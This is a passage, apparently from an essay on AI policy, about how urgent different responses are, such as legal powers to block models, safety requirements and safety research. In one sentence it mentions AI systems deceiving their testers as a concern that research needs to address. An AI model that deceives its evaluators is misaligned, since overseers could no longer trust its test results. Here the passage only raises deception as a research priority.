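| Detailed test requirements | They may improve, if people collect evidence in the meantime |
| Rules for technologies expected late, such as nanotechnology | Little, if a few experts keep watch |

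A response's place in the table has little to do with how strict it is. The power to block a model is a strong measure, but a government can create it now and not use it for years. A detailed list of safety requirements may be milder, but adopting it early can make it worse.

The urgency of safety research is harder to judge because the field covers very different kinds of work. Testing the next generation of models may be much easier once they exist, but finding out whether an AI system is deceiving its testers is urgent if researchers intend to rely on that system's help.

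Some groups will also lose their influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers could together refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. That threat works only while companies need them, so it will lose most of its force once AI can do their research.

None of these responses becomes ten times less valuable when the time horizon grows tenfold during a year's delay. The legal power to block a model, for example, may lose most of its value if a dangerous ability appears that year, but may lose nothing otherwise.
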